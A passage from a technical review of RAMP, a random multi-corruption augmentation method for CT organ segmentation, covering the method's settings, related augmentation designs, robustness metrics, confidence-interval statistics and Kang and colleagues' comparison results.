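The spatial step resamples the image and its labels differently. When a bend puts a voxel between grid points, RAMP averages the neighbouring intensities for the image but copies the nearest label for the mask. Averaging labels would give some voxels the wrong label. For example, if liver is 1, kidney is 2 and spleen is 3, a voxel halfway between liver and spleen would become kidney. Left-right flips also produce wrong labels when the labels name sides, because a flipped left kidney looks like a right kidney but keeps the label "left". Kang and colleagues merge the two kidneys into one class, and advise anyone who keeps them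 separate to switch off that flip or swap the labels.

Keeping the original labels is harder to justify for some corruptions. The ghosting operator adds two to four shifted copies of the image, but the label map includes only the original organ, so the network must learn to ignore the copies. Downsampling by a factor of 3 can erase a structure two voxels wide, yet the label still marks it. The network can then predict the structure only from the surrounding anatomy, and accurate predictions lower the training loss. This may help with a large organ whose edge is hard to see, but with a small lesion it could teach the network to segment things that are no longer visible.

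### What the settings imply

Some arithmetic shows what the network actually trains on, if two, three and four corruptions are equally likely. When the corruption stage runs, it uses three of the 13 operators on average, so any one operator reaches

$$0.85 \times \frac{3}{13} \approx 0.196$$

or about 20% of training images. Families of similar operators are much more common. Five of the 13 add some kind of noise (Gaussian, Rician-like, salt-and-pepper, speckle and the compound corruption), and at least one of them appears in about 67% of images. Four reduce sharpness (the two blurs, resolution degradation and the compound corruption), and at least one of those appears in about 59%.

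There are 78 ways to choose two operators, 286 ways to choose three and 715 ways to choose four, for a total of 1,079 sets. Counting different orders separately gives 19,032 sequences. nnU-Net's default schedule has 250,000 training steps, usually with two image patches each for 3D networks. Kang and colleagues don't confirm that they used this schedule, but under it each set of four operators would come up about 200 times, with new strengths each time. The network would therefore see every combination, but only with a small sample of the possible strengths and orders.

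Almost no image keeps its original intensities. The corruption stage must be skipped and all five intensity changes must fail to trigger:

$$0.15 \times 0.55 \times 0.55 \times 0.60 \times 0.65 \times 0.70 \approx 0.012$$

That is about 1.2% of images. The average image undergoes 4.5 appearance changes, roughly 2 from the intensity stage and 2.5 from the corruption stage. Researchers measure clean accuracy on undamaged scans, which are rare in this training. This is one plausible reason for RAMP's lower clean scores.

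The strength ranges don't start at zero. The mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, or 8 HU on a scale 400 HU wide, which is twice the most common noise level in the lung scans that Highton and colleagues measured. An image can also receive the same type of corruption twice, even though corruptions are picked without replacement. This is because the compound corruption contains its own noise, blur and bias field, and it can be applied to an image that has already received all three.

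### Why order matters

A blur that follows noise averages much of it away. For white noise and a three-dimensional Gaussian blur of $b$ voxels, with $b$ around 1 or more, the share of the standard deviation that survives is approximately

$$\left(4\pi b^2\right)^{-3/4}$$

With $b = 1$, blurring multiplies the standard deviation of existing noise by 0.15. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 therefore falls to about 0.015 if the blur is applied after it, and stays at 0.10 if the blur is applied first. On a 400 HU scale, the same two operators leave about 6 HU of noise in one order and 40 HU in the other.

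RAMP applies blur before noise or noise before blur with equal probability. Both orders have a counterpart in a scanner, where blur from the X-ray source comes before the noise and smoothing by the reconstruction kernel comes after it.

Order also matters for contrast reduction. Suppose liver and kidney differ by 25 HU, the noise is 40 HU, and RAMP blends the image 60% of the way towards its mean. If the noise is added before the blend, the difference shrinks to 10 HU and the noise to 16 HU. If it is added afterwards, the difference is also 10 HU but the noise stays at 40 HU, so the organs are harder to separate because the ratio of difference to noise is 2.5 times lower.

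Repeated clipping can also permanently erase the difference between two tissues. For example, raising the brightness by 0.40 pushes tissues at 0.65 and 0.90 past 1, where clipping makes them identical, and no later step can separate them. If RAMP first blends the image halfway towards a mean of 0.30, the tissues move to 0.475 and 0.60, and after the same brightening they remain distinct at 0.875 and 1.00. Clipping also causes Gaussian noise to brighten dark areas on average. At a voxel value of 0, it removes the negative half of the noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 raises the average by 0.04.

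The compound corruption always adds noise first, then blur, then a bias field. A single level sets the strength of all three, with the blur at five times the level and the bias field at three times. Because the blur is applied after the noise, it smooths some of the noise away at higher levels. If the level is also the noise's standard deviation, a level of 0.03 leaves 0.03 of noise, because the blur is too narrow to have much effect. A level of 0.075 leaves about 0.064, and the maximum of 0.15 leaves only about 0.035. As the level rises, blur and shading get steadily worse, but the noise peaks halfway and then declines.

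Kang and colleagues ran no experiment on order, so whether random order helps compared with a fixed one is unknown.

### What nnU-Net already does

The baseline in Kang and colleagues' comparison is nnU-Net with its standard training, so that network has already met several of RAMP's corruptions in weaker form. Isensee and colleagues apply their augmentations in a fixed order, with a separate random draw for each:

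| Operation, in order | Chance for a CT patch | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and scaling | 20% each | Scale 0.7–1.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 15% | SD 0–0.316 |
| Gaussian blur | 10% | SD 0.5–1.5 voxels |
| Brightness | 15% | × 0.7–1.3 |
| Contrast | 15% | × 0.65–1.5 |
| Low resolution | 12.5% | Factor 1–2 |
| Gamma | 15%, plus 15% on the inverted image | Exponent 0.7–1.5 |
| Mirroring | 50% per axis | – |

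The rotation and scaling figures come from *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography* (2025). The noise figures come from *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues, 2026), an MRI study that follows the same recipe. Published accounts of the default differ somewhat, so two groups that both report "default nnU-Net" may have trained with somewhat different augmentation. The cardiac study, for example, reports a 20% chance of blur, with a maximum of 1.0 voxel, and a 30% chance of ordinary gamma.

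The cardiac study calls nnU-Net's recipe "aggressive", but it is mild compared with RAMP. Based on the table's figures, about a third of patches keep their original intensities, apart from interpolation when they are rotated or scaled. nnU-Net decides at random whether to apply each degradation, independently of the others, so a patch can receive several. However, only about 4% of patches receive two or more of noise, blur and low resolution, whereas 85% of RAMP's images receive at least two corruptions.

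The strength of nnU-Net's noise depends on the dataset because the software first divides CT values by the standard deviation of the labelled tissue. For the public liver dataset, that deviation is 39 HU, so the strongest noise is about 12 HU. For the lung dataset, the deviation is 325 HU and the strongest noise is over 100 HU. RAMP's maximum would be 44 HU with nnU-Net's liver clipping range of −17 to 201 HU. An abdominal nnU-Net has therefore trained on some noise, but much less than RAMP can apply.

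nnU-Net's default augmentation has two gaps that matter for CT. First, it never adds a constant to the whole scan, as RAMP's intensity shift does. nnU-Net subtracts the dataset's average before it augments, so its brightness step, which multiplies by 0.7 to 1.3, stretches values away from that average or squeezes them towards it. In the liver dataset, a voxel at 60 HU moves to somewhere between 48 and 72 HU, while one at the average of 99 HU doesn't move. Second, nnU-Net always adds noise before blurring, so the model never trains on strong, sharp noise over a blurred image. The default also has no stripes, ghosts, bias field or salt-and-pepper noise.

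Kang and colleagues don't say whether RAMP adds to nnU-Net's default augmentation or replaces it. RAMP's own list doesn't include rotation or scaling. If RAMP replaced the default, its networks were trained with the corruptions but without rotation and scaling, and a difference in scores would reflect both changes.

### Earlier designs

Random stacking came to CT from work on photographs. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues published in 2020, runs several short chains of operations on copies of one photograph, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original. It also adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the clean and altered versions disagree, which Di Salvo and colleagues call a consistency loss. RAMP uses a single chain, doesn't blend the original back in, and has no such penalty. AugMix would need changes to work for segmentation because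 some of its operations rotate or shift the image. This doesn't affect a label like "dog", but a blend of shifted scans would show the liver in several positions, and no single outline would fit them all.

BigAug (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is RAMP's closest forerunner in medical segmentation. It applies up to nine operations in sequence: sharpening, blur and noise; changes in brightness, contrast and overall intensity; and rotation, scaling and deformation. Zhang and colleagues trained on data from one source and tested on data from others, and accuracy fell less than with conventional augmentation. These tests support the method because the differences between sources were real rather than simulated, but the images were MRI and ultrasound. None of BigAug's operations simulates streaks, bands or ghosts.

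To train classifiers for small medical images, Di Salvo and colleagues apply one corruption at a time. They pick at random from the corruptions suited to the type of image, plus a "no change" option, and draw a strength between the mildest and most severe test levels. Abdominal CT has 13 corruptions, so about 7% of images stay unchanged. On three abdominal CT datasets, this method raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by 7.4 to 7.8 points on corrupted test images. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, raised it by 2.9 to 5.0 points. The comparison favours Di Salvo and colleagues' method because its training used the same corruptions as the test. They left applying several corruptions in sequence to future work, which RAMP in effect does for segmentation.

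In *Domain-specific cues improve robustness of deep learning-based segmentation of CT volumes*, Kloenne, Niehaus and colleagues (2020) tried to imitate how CT scans vary in practice. They skipped or interpolated slices to imitate different slice spacings, rotated scans by no more than 16° because patients lie roughly straight, added Gaussian noise, and slightly moved or resized the intensity window. They compared this with a general recipe of unrestricted rotation, scaling, shearing, gamma, contrast, brightness and noise. They sorted the scans by number of slices before dividing them, so that each network was tested on volumes unlike those it had trained on. Average Dice for kidney tumours and livers was about the same under both recipes, but the standard deviation between scans was about ten times smaller with the CT-specific one.

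That result is useful in a clinic, where one badly wrong outline can matter more than a small change in the average. But it concerns variation in slice number and thickness, and Kloenne and colleagues didn't test on corrupted scans. Both recipes included Gaussian noise, so noise alone cannot explain the difference. The CT-specific recipe leaves out blur, streaks and motion.

FBPAug, which Saparov and colleagues proposed in 2021, computes projections from a reconstructed slice, applies a different reconstruction filter and back-projects the result. This imitates a change of kernel and alters sharpness and noise texture together, as a real kernel does. RAMP instead draws blur, sharpening and noise independently. Training with FBPAug made a network's outlines agree much more closely between smooth and sharp reconstructions of the same scans. However, FBPAug doesn't simulate motion, metal or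 a shift in HU, and projecting every training slice takes extra computation.

A different approach is to disturb the network's internal signals and leave the image alone. Pan, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-based Multi-Organ CT Segmentation with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, begin by passing a scan through the first layers of the network to get its features, the numbers those layers compute. They add random noise to the features and a small step of 0.003 in the direction that most increases the segmentation error. From the disturbed features they keep only the mean $\mu^{\text{adv}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma^{\text{adv}}$, and impose these on the clean ones:

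$$f^{\text{noisy}} = \sigma^{\text{adv}}\,\frac{f^{\text{clean}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^{\text{clean}}} + \mu^{\text{adv}}$$

The disturbance changes the level and spread of the features but keeps their spatial pattern. The network trains on both the original and the disturbed features. This method doesn't require choosing in advance which degradations to simulate, but no one knows which real degradations the disturbance resembles.

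With this training, nnU-Net's average Dice rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on clean scans and from 0.48 to 0.67 under the strongest noise. The test set was 12 of the 60 patients, and Gaussian noise was the only corruption. Some of the baseline's scores are hard to believe. Under the strongest noise, the left lung scored 0.19 without the method and 0.71 with it, yet the stated standard deviation of the noise was only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. If that scale spanned 4,000 HU, the noise was 20 HU, far less than the gap of several hundred HU between lung and soft tissue. The stated noise levels may be variances, or the baseline may have been trained without nnU-Net's usual noise augmentation. In either case, the gain would be a poor guide to how much the method would improve a standard nnU-Net.

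Phitidis and colleagues use corruption to teach a network to ignore bad images rather than segment them. Their network receives up to four types of MRI image of the same brain. During training, they make some of these images almost or completely useless by applying one of eight corruptions to each, such as extreme noise or a near-total loss of contrast. An extra penalty applies whenever the network gives weight to a corrupted image, so it learns to rely on the others. Phitidis and colleagues argue that this keeps the network from wasting capacity on images that can't be recovered. A CT model usually has no second image to use instead, so the nearest equivalent would be to reject the scan. RAMP's training doesn't allow this and requires a full outline of even the worst image.

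## How is the gap between clean and degraded performance measured?

A corruption test runs a trained model on clean scans and then on damaged copies of the same scans. Kang and colleagues used 13 corruptions at five severity levels, which gives 66 Dice scores per patient, one clean and 65 corrupted. Researchers condense these scores into a few summary numbers, some of which can make the worse of two models look like the better one.

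### The basic scores

Let $D_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's average Dice score on the unaltered test scans, and $D_{c,s}$ its average on the same scans after corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. With $C$ corruption families and $S$ levels, the usual summaries are

$$D_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} D_{c,s}, \qquad \text{gap} = D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{gap}}{D_{\text{clean}}}$$

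The first is the mean corrupted Dice, and the second is the robustness gap. Worst-case Dice is the lowest score across the corruptions. In the table below, it is the lowest average score in any one setting. The two models and their scores are invented.

| Test images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Noise, mild | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Noise, severe | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Blur, mild | 0.86 | 0.77 |
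| Blur, severe | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Stripes, mild | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stripes, severe | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mean corrupted Dice | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Robustness gap | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Relative loss | 19% | 12% |
| Worst-case Dice | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Model B's gap is about half of Model A's, yet Model A scores at least as well on every kind of image. Model B's gap is smaller only because its clean score is lower. It scores 0.12 below Model A on clean images and, on average, 0.04 below on corrupted ones. Dividing the gap by the clean score doesn't fix this, because Model B also has the smaller relative loss. In the extreme case, a program that drew the same standard liver on every scan would have a gap of zero.

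Expressing the change in the gap as a percentage can make this worse. Going from Model A to Model B "reduces the robustness gap by 47%" without improving performance on either clean or corrupted scans. Kang and colleagues report a reduction of this kind for RAMP, from 0.264 to 0.064. About 0.06 of that 0.20 reduction comes from RAMP's lower clean score rather than from better outlines on corrupted scans. A study should therefore always report both the clean and corrupted averages, because readers can't recover them from the gap alone.

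### Two definitions of the worst case

Kang and colleagues define worst-case Dice twice, in different ways. Their formula takes the lowest of the averages for each corruption type. Their description of the test protocol instead takes each patient's lowest score over all 65 settings, then averages those minimums over patients. Suppose Model A's averages came from just two patients:

| Setting | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average |
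|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Noise, severe | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Blur, mild | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Blur, severe | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Stripes, mild | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Stripes, severe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Averaged over both levels and both patients, the scores are 0.71 for noise, 0.81 for blur and 0.67 for stripes, so the formula gives 0.67. The protocol averages the patients' lowest scores, 0.30 and 0.40, which gives 0.35. Taking the lowest of the six setting averages, as in the first table, gives 0.54. The average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages, because each patient's lowest score is at most that patient's score in any setting.

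The formula Kang and colleagues describe can't produce RAMP's published worst-case score of 0.439 on the five-organ test, because the lowest of RAMP's 13 family averages is 0.649. The score could instead come from the protocol or from the lowest single setting.

The minimum of the averages identifies the condition that is hardest for patients in general. The average of the minimums measures how bad the worst copy is for a typical patient. Adding settings to a test can lower this second score but never raise it, so a score from 65 settings is not comparable with one from ten. A count of unusable outlines is often more useful in a clinic. If a Dice score below 0.50 makes an outline unusable, two of the 12 outlines in the table fail, and neither definition gives that count.

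### Weighting the severity levels

A plain average gives an extreme corruption as much influence as a mild one. In their MRI benchmark, Boone and colleagues reduce the influence of the severe levels, which they expect to be rarer in practice. Their degradation score for a corruption $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Deg}_T = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s\,(D_{\text{clean}} - D_{T,s})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s}, \qquad w_s = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^s$$

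Each severity level counts two-thirds as much as the one before, a ratio that was chosen rather than measured. The five levels contribute about 38%, 26%, 17%, 11% and 8% of the total, so the mildest has about five times the influence of the most severe.

Weighting doesn't solve the problem with the gap, because the score still measures a fall from the clean result. With two levels, the weights are 60% and 40%, and the average degradation is 0.151 for Model A and 0.076 for Model B, so Model B ranks first. Boone and colleagues also define a weighted mean Dice, which includes the clean scans at level 0 with a weight of 1. Model A ranks first on that score, with 0.82 to Model B's 0.74. They intend the weighted mean for choosing a model to deploy, and the degradation score for studying robustness separately from clean accuracy.

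Researchers also calculate the change in the standard deviation of scores across patients, since an average can hide opposite changes. When Highton and colleagues added noise to lung scans, some nodule outlines improved because the noise obscured features that the network had wrongly labelled as nodules. Others got worse, and the spread between patients grew.

Highton and colleagues replace the two-thirds rule for noise with weights from real scans. Starting from the usual 4 HU in their lung dataset, LUNA 16, they fitted a curve to the frequencies of noise at or above that level, and divided its height at each test level by its height at 4 HU. The weights were 0.221 at 10 HU, 0.044 at 20 HU and 0.006 at 50 HU, with zero for the more severe levels. (They list six weights for seven levels, but the missing one is presumably another zero.)

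After normalisation, the 10 HU level makes up 82% of the score and the 50 HU level 2%. If a model's Dice fell from 0.90 to zero at 50 HU, its score would drop by only 0.02, and a collapse at 100 HU would not lower it at all. These weights are reasonable for predicting average performance on scans like those in LUNA 16. The score would be a poor measure of safety for a hospital starting a low-dose programme, because its scans may be much noisier.

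The uneven spacing of the noise levels is another problem. The height of the curve at 20 HU gives the frequency of noise close to 20 HU, but in the test that level represents all noise between roughly 15 and 35 HU, while the 10 HU level represents a much narrower range, about 7 to 15 HU. Multiplying each weight by the width of its range changes the shares from 82%, 16% and 2% to about 61%, 30% and 8%. Highton and colleagues don't make this correction. They also weight only noise by frequency, because streaks from metal are hard to measure in a finished image.

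### What equal weighting assumes

Kang and colleagues calculate the mean corrupted Dice by weighting all 65 settings (13 corruptions at five levels each) equally. This average would predict performance in a hospital only if all 13 corruptions were equally common there, at all five levels. The five corruptions that add noise carry 38% of the weight, and the three of those without a close counterpart in CT (Rician-like, speckle and salt-and-pepper) carry 23%, while metal streaks are not included. Adding another type of noise to the test would change every model's score even if the models stayed the same.

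Using equal weights also means assuming that the same level number represents similar damage in each family, but there is no natural way to match a level of blur to a level of stripes.

Weights can sensibly reflect how harmful the errors could be as well as how often each degradation occurs. A rare degradation may deserve more weight than a common one if the resulting outline is dangerously wrong and looks plausible. If a study reports the score for every corruption at every level, each hospital can compute an average with its own weights.

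### Errors that Dice does not show

Because Dice hides the kind of error, Boone and colleagues add a distance. For a point $p$ and an outline $X$, let $\rho(p,X)$ be the distance from $p$ to the nearest point of $X$. The Hausdorff distance between a reference $A$ and a prediction $B$ is then

$$d_H = \max\left\{\max_{a\in A}\rho(a,B),\ \max_{b\in B}\rho(b,A)\right\}$$

The Hausdorff distance is the farthest that any point on either outline lies from the other outline. A single stray voxel can determine the result, so Boone and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction instead of the maximum, a measure called HD95. On clean MRI scans of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, their networks trained on large and small image patches had similar Dice scores, 0.86 and 0.85, but HD95 values of 1.5 mm and 10.4 mm, respectively.

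HD95 can also miss errors. Suppose a model outlines all 100,000 voxels of a liver correctly and also marks 100 voxels in the pelvis. Dice is 0.9995 and HD95 is zero, because the stray voxels are only 0.1% of the prediction. HD95 has no finite value for an empty prediction. Boone and colleagues leave empty predictions out of the average and report how many there were. Without that count, a model could improve its average distance by returning nothing on the hardest scans. Another measure, normalised surface distance, is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other, such as 2 mm.

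Organ size also affects the gap, since the same boundary shift lowers Dice more in a small organ. A few small organs can therefore dominate an average over all organs. If an organ is absent from both the reference and the prediction, Dice is zero divided by zero, so a study needs to state how it scores such cases.

For many uses, the volume matters more than the overlap:

$$\text{volume error} = \frac{|B| - |A|}{|A|}$$

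Studies should report whether each volume error is positive or negative, because a model that always underestimates needs a different correction from one that errs in both directions. They should also report the average size of the errors, ignoring sign, since errors of +10% and −10% average to zero. Boone and colleagues point out that a missed region may produce a suspiciously small volume, which software can flag, while falsely marked tissue can leave the total within the normal range. In that case, only someone looking at the image would notice the error.

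Clinicians also use outlines to measure average HU inside an organ, for example to estimate fat in the liver. Suppose an outline covers the whole liver, which averages 60 HU, but 5% of the voxels in the outline are surrounding fat at −100 HU. Dice is still 0.97, but the measured average is 52 HU instead of 60. Degradation can also change the average when the outline is perfect. If it raises every HU value by 30, the average rises by 30 too. Measuring the average inside the predicted outline on the clean scan gives the error from the outline alone, and measuring it on the degraded scan gives the total error.

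André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the metric should fit the task, and refer to the Metrics Reloaded guidelines (Maier-Hein and colleagues, 2024). In practice, a test for radiotherapy planning needs a boundary distance, and one for liver volumetry needs the volume error. Kang and colleagues report only Dice, and name volume error and effects on surgical planning as future work.

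### Agreement with an expert or with the model itself

So far, the reference has been an expert's outline. A cheaper option is to compare a model's outline on the corrupted scan with its own outline on the clean one. If $A$ is the expert's outline, and $B_{\text{clean}}$ and $B_{\text{corr}}$ are the model's two outputs, the two scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathrm{Dice}(A, B_{\text{corr}}), \qquad \text{consistency} = \mathrm{Dice}(B_{\text{clean}}, B_{\text{corr}})$$

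Measuring consistency doesn't require an expert, so a hospital could do it on thousands of its own scans. Consistency is useful for follow-up, where a change in image quality between two visits shouldn't look like growth or shrinkage of an organ. For example, FBPAug training made segmentations of smooth and sharp reconstructions agree more closely.

Consistency between a model's outlines on the clean and degraded scans doesn't measure whether either outline is right. A model that misses the same fifth of the liver on both scans has a consistency of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.89. Consistency can also fall when accuracy rises, as it would for the lung scans in which added noise removed false nodules. Kang and colleagues, Boone and colleagues, and Highton and colleagues all score against reference outlines. Their results shouldn't be compared with consistency scores, although papers may call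 both "Dice under corruption".

### The patient is the unit

Kang and colleagues describe their mean corrupted Dice as an average over 12,025 volumes, made up of 65 corrupted copies for each of 185 patients. The statistical sample size is 185, because all copies of a scan share the same anatomy and reference outline. A patient with an unusual liver, for example, is likely to be hard to segment in many of the copies. Adding more copies per patient gives no information about how the model performs on other patients.

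This matters for the confidence interval, a range around an average that reflects how much the result would vary with a different sample of patients. For an average Dice score $\bar{D}$ over $n$ patients with standard deviation $SD$, the standard 95% interval is

$$\bar{D} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{SD}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from a statistical table and is about 1.97 for 185 patients. The correct procedure is to average each patient's 65 scores first, which leaves 185 numbers. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the interval is ±0.015. Putting 12,025 into the formula with the same standard deviation gives ±0.002, about eight times too narrow. The same rule applies to the bootstrap, which estimates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set with replacement. Each draw should pick a patient and take all 65 copies together.

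The standard deviation and the confidence interval are easy to confuse because both may appear after a "±" sign. As André and colleagues explain, testing more patients narrows the interval around the average but doesn't reduce the spread between patients. Their study compared methods for computing intervals across 24 segmentation and classification tasks. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the metric and the averaging method.

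Most segmentation papers report no confidence interval. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from a major 2023 conference on medical image computing in *Confidence intervals uncovered*. More than half reported no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. For 77 papers with enough information, they estimated the intervals. The median width was 0.03, while the median lead of the best method over the second-best was 0.01.

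To do this, they estimated missing standard deviations from the average Dice score $\bar{D}$, in percent:

$$\ln(SD) = 2.0310 + 0.0726\,\bar{D} - 0.0008\,\bar{D}^2$$

Kang and colleagues give no intervals for their results. For their baseline nnU-Net's clean score of 87.4%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 9.6 points, or an interval of about ±0.014 in Dice. This estimate is rough because the formula's last coefficient has only one significant digit, and rounding alone could put the interval anywhere from ±0.010 to ±0.020. Differences of 0.01 between methods therefore deserve little confidence without a closer analysis, but RAMP's gain of 0.143 in mean corrupted Dice is far too large for the choice of test patients to explain.

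### Comparing two models

When two models segment the same patients, the comparison should be paired, which means calculating the difference between their scores for each patient and then the confidence interval for the mean difference. This removes much of the variation that comes from some patients being harder than others. For example, if both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 over 185 patients and a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference is ±0.021 when the models are treated as separate groups and ±0.009 when they are paired. Two models can therefore differ reliably even if their separate intervals overlap.

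The robustness gap is also calculated for each patient, as the difference between the patient's clean score and average corrupted score. Comparing two models' gaps means subtracting one model's gap from the other's for each patient.

Dice scores are often skewed, with most near the top and a few near zero. Boone and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate the high ranks. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 65 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0008. Without the correction, about three of the 65 would appear significant by chance if the models were equally good.

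A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, because almost any difference becomes significant with enough patients. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest borrowing the superiority margin from clinical trials. Researchers would set a minimum improvement beforehand, such as 0.02, and claim success only if the whole confidence interval lies above it.

### Repeated training

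All these intervals describe one trained network. Training involves chance, including in the network's starting weights and the corruptions applied to each image, so a second run with the same settings produces a different network. André and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a trained model from uncertainty about the whole training procedure. A hospital buying a finished product needs the first, because its network is already fixed. Showing that one augmentation method is better than another also requires the second, which means training several networks with each method, using different random seeds, and reporting the spread between runs.

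Kang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but they give three different clean Dice scores for the full RAMP method on the five-organ test: 0.816 in the main comparison, 0.786 in the component study, and 0.804 in the studies of corruption number and probability. They don't explain the differences. If the scores come from separate runs with the same settings, chance in training alone can change Dice by 0.03, which is as large as many of the effects that such studies try to measure.

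## What does multi-corruption training gain, and what does it cost?

A network trained with RAMP scored about 0.14 higher in Dice than a standard nnU-Net on corrupted scans and about 0.06 lower on clean ones. Both figures come from a single preprint. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile for a hospital depends on how many of its scans are badly degraded, and in what way.

### The experiment

Kang and colleagues took 1,228 scans from TotalSegmentator, a public CT dataset with outlines of many structures, and kept the outlines of five organs: liver, spleen, kidney, heart and colon. They trained on 859 scans, used 184 for validation and tested on the remaining 185. After each round of training they scored the network on the validation scans, then kept the version with the highest Dice. They don't mention corrupting the validation scans, so this choice probably favoured accuracy on clean scans.

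The second test set was AbdomenCT-1K, a collection of abdominal scans taken at several medical centres on scanners from several makers. None of the networks trained on it.

The five networks had the same design and training schedule and differed only in augmentation. One used standard nnU-Net training. The "intensity" network trained with changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, the "geometric" one with flips and deformation, and the "artefact" one with a selection of artefact-like corruptions that Kang and colleagues don't list. The fifth used full RAMP. Each network segmented the clean version and all 65 corrupted versions of every test scan.

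| Test set | Training | Clean Dice | Mean corrupted Dice | Robustness gap | Worst-case Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five organs | nnU-Net | 0.874 | 0.610 | 0.264 | 0.001 |
| Five organs | Intensity | 0.864 | 0.662 | 0.202 | 0.086 |
| Five organs | Geometric | 0.902 | 0.481 | 0.422 | 0.000 |
| Five organs | Artefact | 0.889 | 0.553 | 0.336 | 0.000 |
| Five organs | RAMP | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.064 | 0.439 |
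| AbdomenCT-1K | nnU-Net | 0.923 | 0.633 | 0.290 | 0.000 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | Intensity | 0.865 | 0.620 | 0.244 | 0.016 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | Geometric | 0.925 | 0.453 | 0.471 | 0.000 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | Artefact | 0.929 | 0.521 | 0.408 | 0.000 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | RAMP | 0.859 | 0.789 | 0.070 | 0.382 |

In both tests, RAMP scores highest on corrupted scans and lowest on clean ones. On the five organs, intensity augmentation achieves about a third of RAMP's improvement over nnU-Net on corrupted scans (0.052 of 0.143) and lowers the score on clean scans by only 0.010. On AbdomenCT-1K, however, the network trained with intensity augmentation scores below nnU-Net on both clean and corrupted scans.

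The geometric and artefact networks do worse than nnU-Net on corrupted scans. This suggests that their augmentation replaced nnU-Net's default noise and blur instead of adding to them, so they were probably trained with less noise. If RAMP also replaced the defaults, it lacked nnU-Net's rotation and scaling, which may explain some of its drop in performance on clean scans.

Kang and colleagues give too little attention to the "clean" half of the AbdomenCT-1K test. Those scans are unaltered, but they come from hospitals and scanners outside the training set, so they are the only real distribution shift in the main comparison. RAMP came last on them, 0.064 behind nnU-Net, so its tolerance of 13 simulated corruptions gave no visible advantage when the hospital changed. This doesn't show that RAMP would fail on poor scans, since the scans in a curated dataset may be quite good.

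### Where the gain comes from

For each corruption family, Kang and colleagues compare RAMP with the network that did best on it among the other four. This is a demanding comparison because none of the four was best on every family.

| Corruption | Best other, five organs | RAMP, five organs | Difference | Difference, AbdomenCT-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.293 | 0.702 | +0.409 | +0.507 |
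| Compound | 0.379 | 0.669 | +0.290 | +0.286 |
| Stripes | 0.582 | 0.770 | +0.188 | +0.392 |
| Bias field | 0.621 | 0.760 | +0.139 | +0.326 |
| Rician-like noise | 0.554 | 0.649 | +0.095 | +0.145 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.610 | 0.700 | +0.090 | +0.155 |
| Intensity shift | 0.788 | 0.766 | −0.022 | +0.030 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.830 | 0.800 | −0.030 | −0.010 |
| Ghosting | 0.838 | 0.798 | −0.040 | −0.026 |
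| Downsampling | 0.870 | 0.807 | −0.063 | −0.068 |
| Motion blur | 0.876 | 0.797 | −0.079 | −0.068 |
| Speckle noise | 0.877 | 0.791 | −0.086 | −0.078 |
| Blur | 0.863 | 0.776 | −0.087 | −0.064 |

On the five organs, RAMP leads in six corruption families and trails in seven. Its average lead over the best rival is 0.062, but this falls to 0.033 when salt-and-pepper noise is excluded.

RAMP loses to the best conventional network on blur, motion blur, downsampling and speckle because these corruptions leave little damage to prevent. The conventional networks' best scores on them, 0.863 to 0.877, are close to their clean scores. RAMP trails the best network by 0.063 to 0.087 on these corruptions, similar to its gap of 0.086 on clean scans.

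It is less clear why these corruptions did so little harm, because Kang and colleagues don't explain how their severity levels (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25) set the blur width or downsampling factor. If the blur's standard deviation is five times the level, as in the compound corruption, it ranges from 0.25 to 1.25 voxels, and the narrowest blur would hardly change a scan. For Gaussian noise, the level may be the standard deviation itself. On a scale 400 HU wide, the middle level would then be 60 HU and the highest would be 100 HU, more than any noise in RAMP's training. The same severity level may therefore produce mild blur but extreme noise.

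RAMP loses on blur and reduced resolution, its closest imitations of real CT degradation, which is a drawback for hospital use. It gains most on salt-and-pepper noise, which a CT reconstruction would hardly ever produce. The gains on Gaussian noise, 0.090 and 0.155, are probably the most relevant to low-dose scanning, although the noise's texture doesn't match that of CT noise. These gains are worth having but much smaller than the gain on salt-and-pepper noise.

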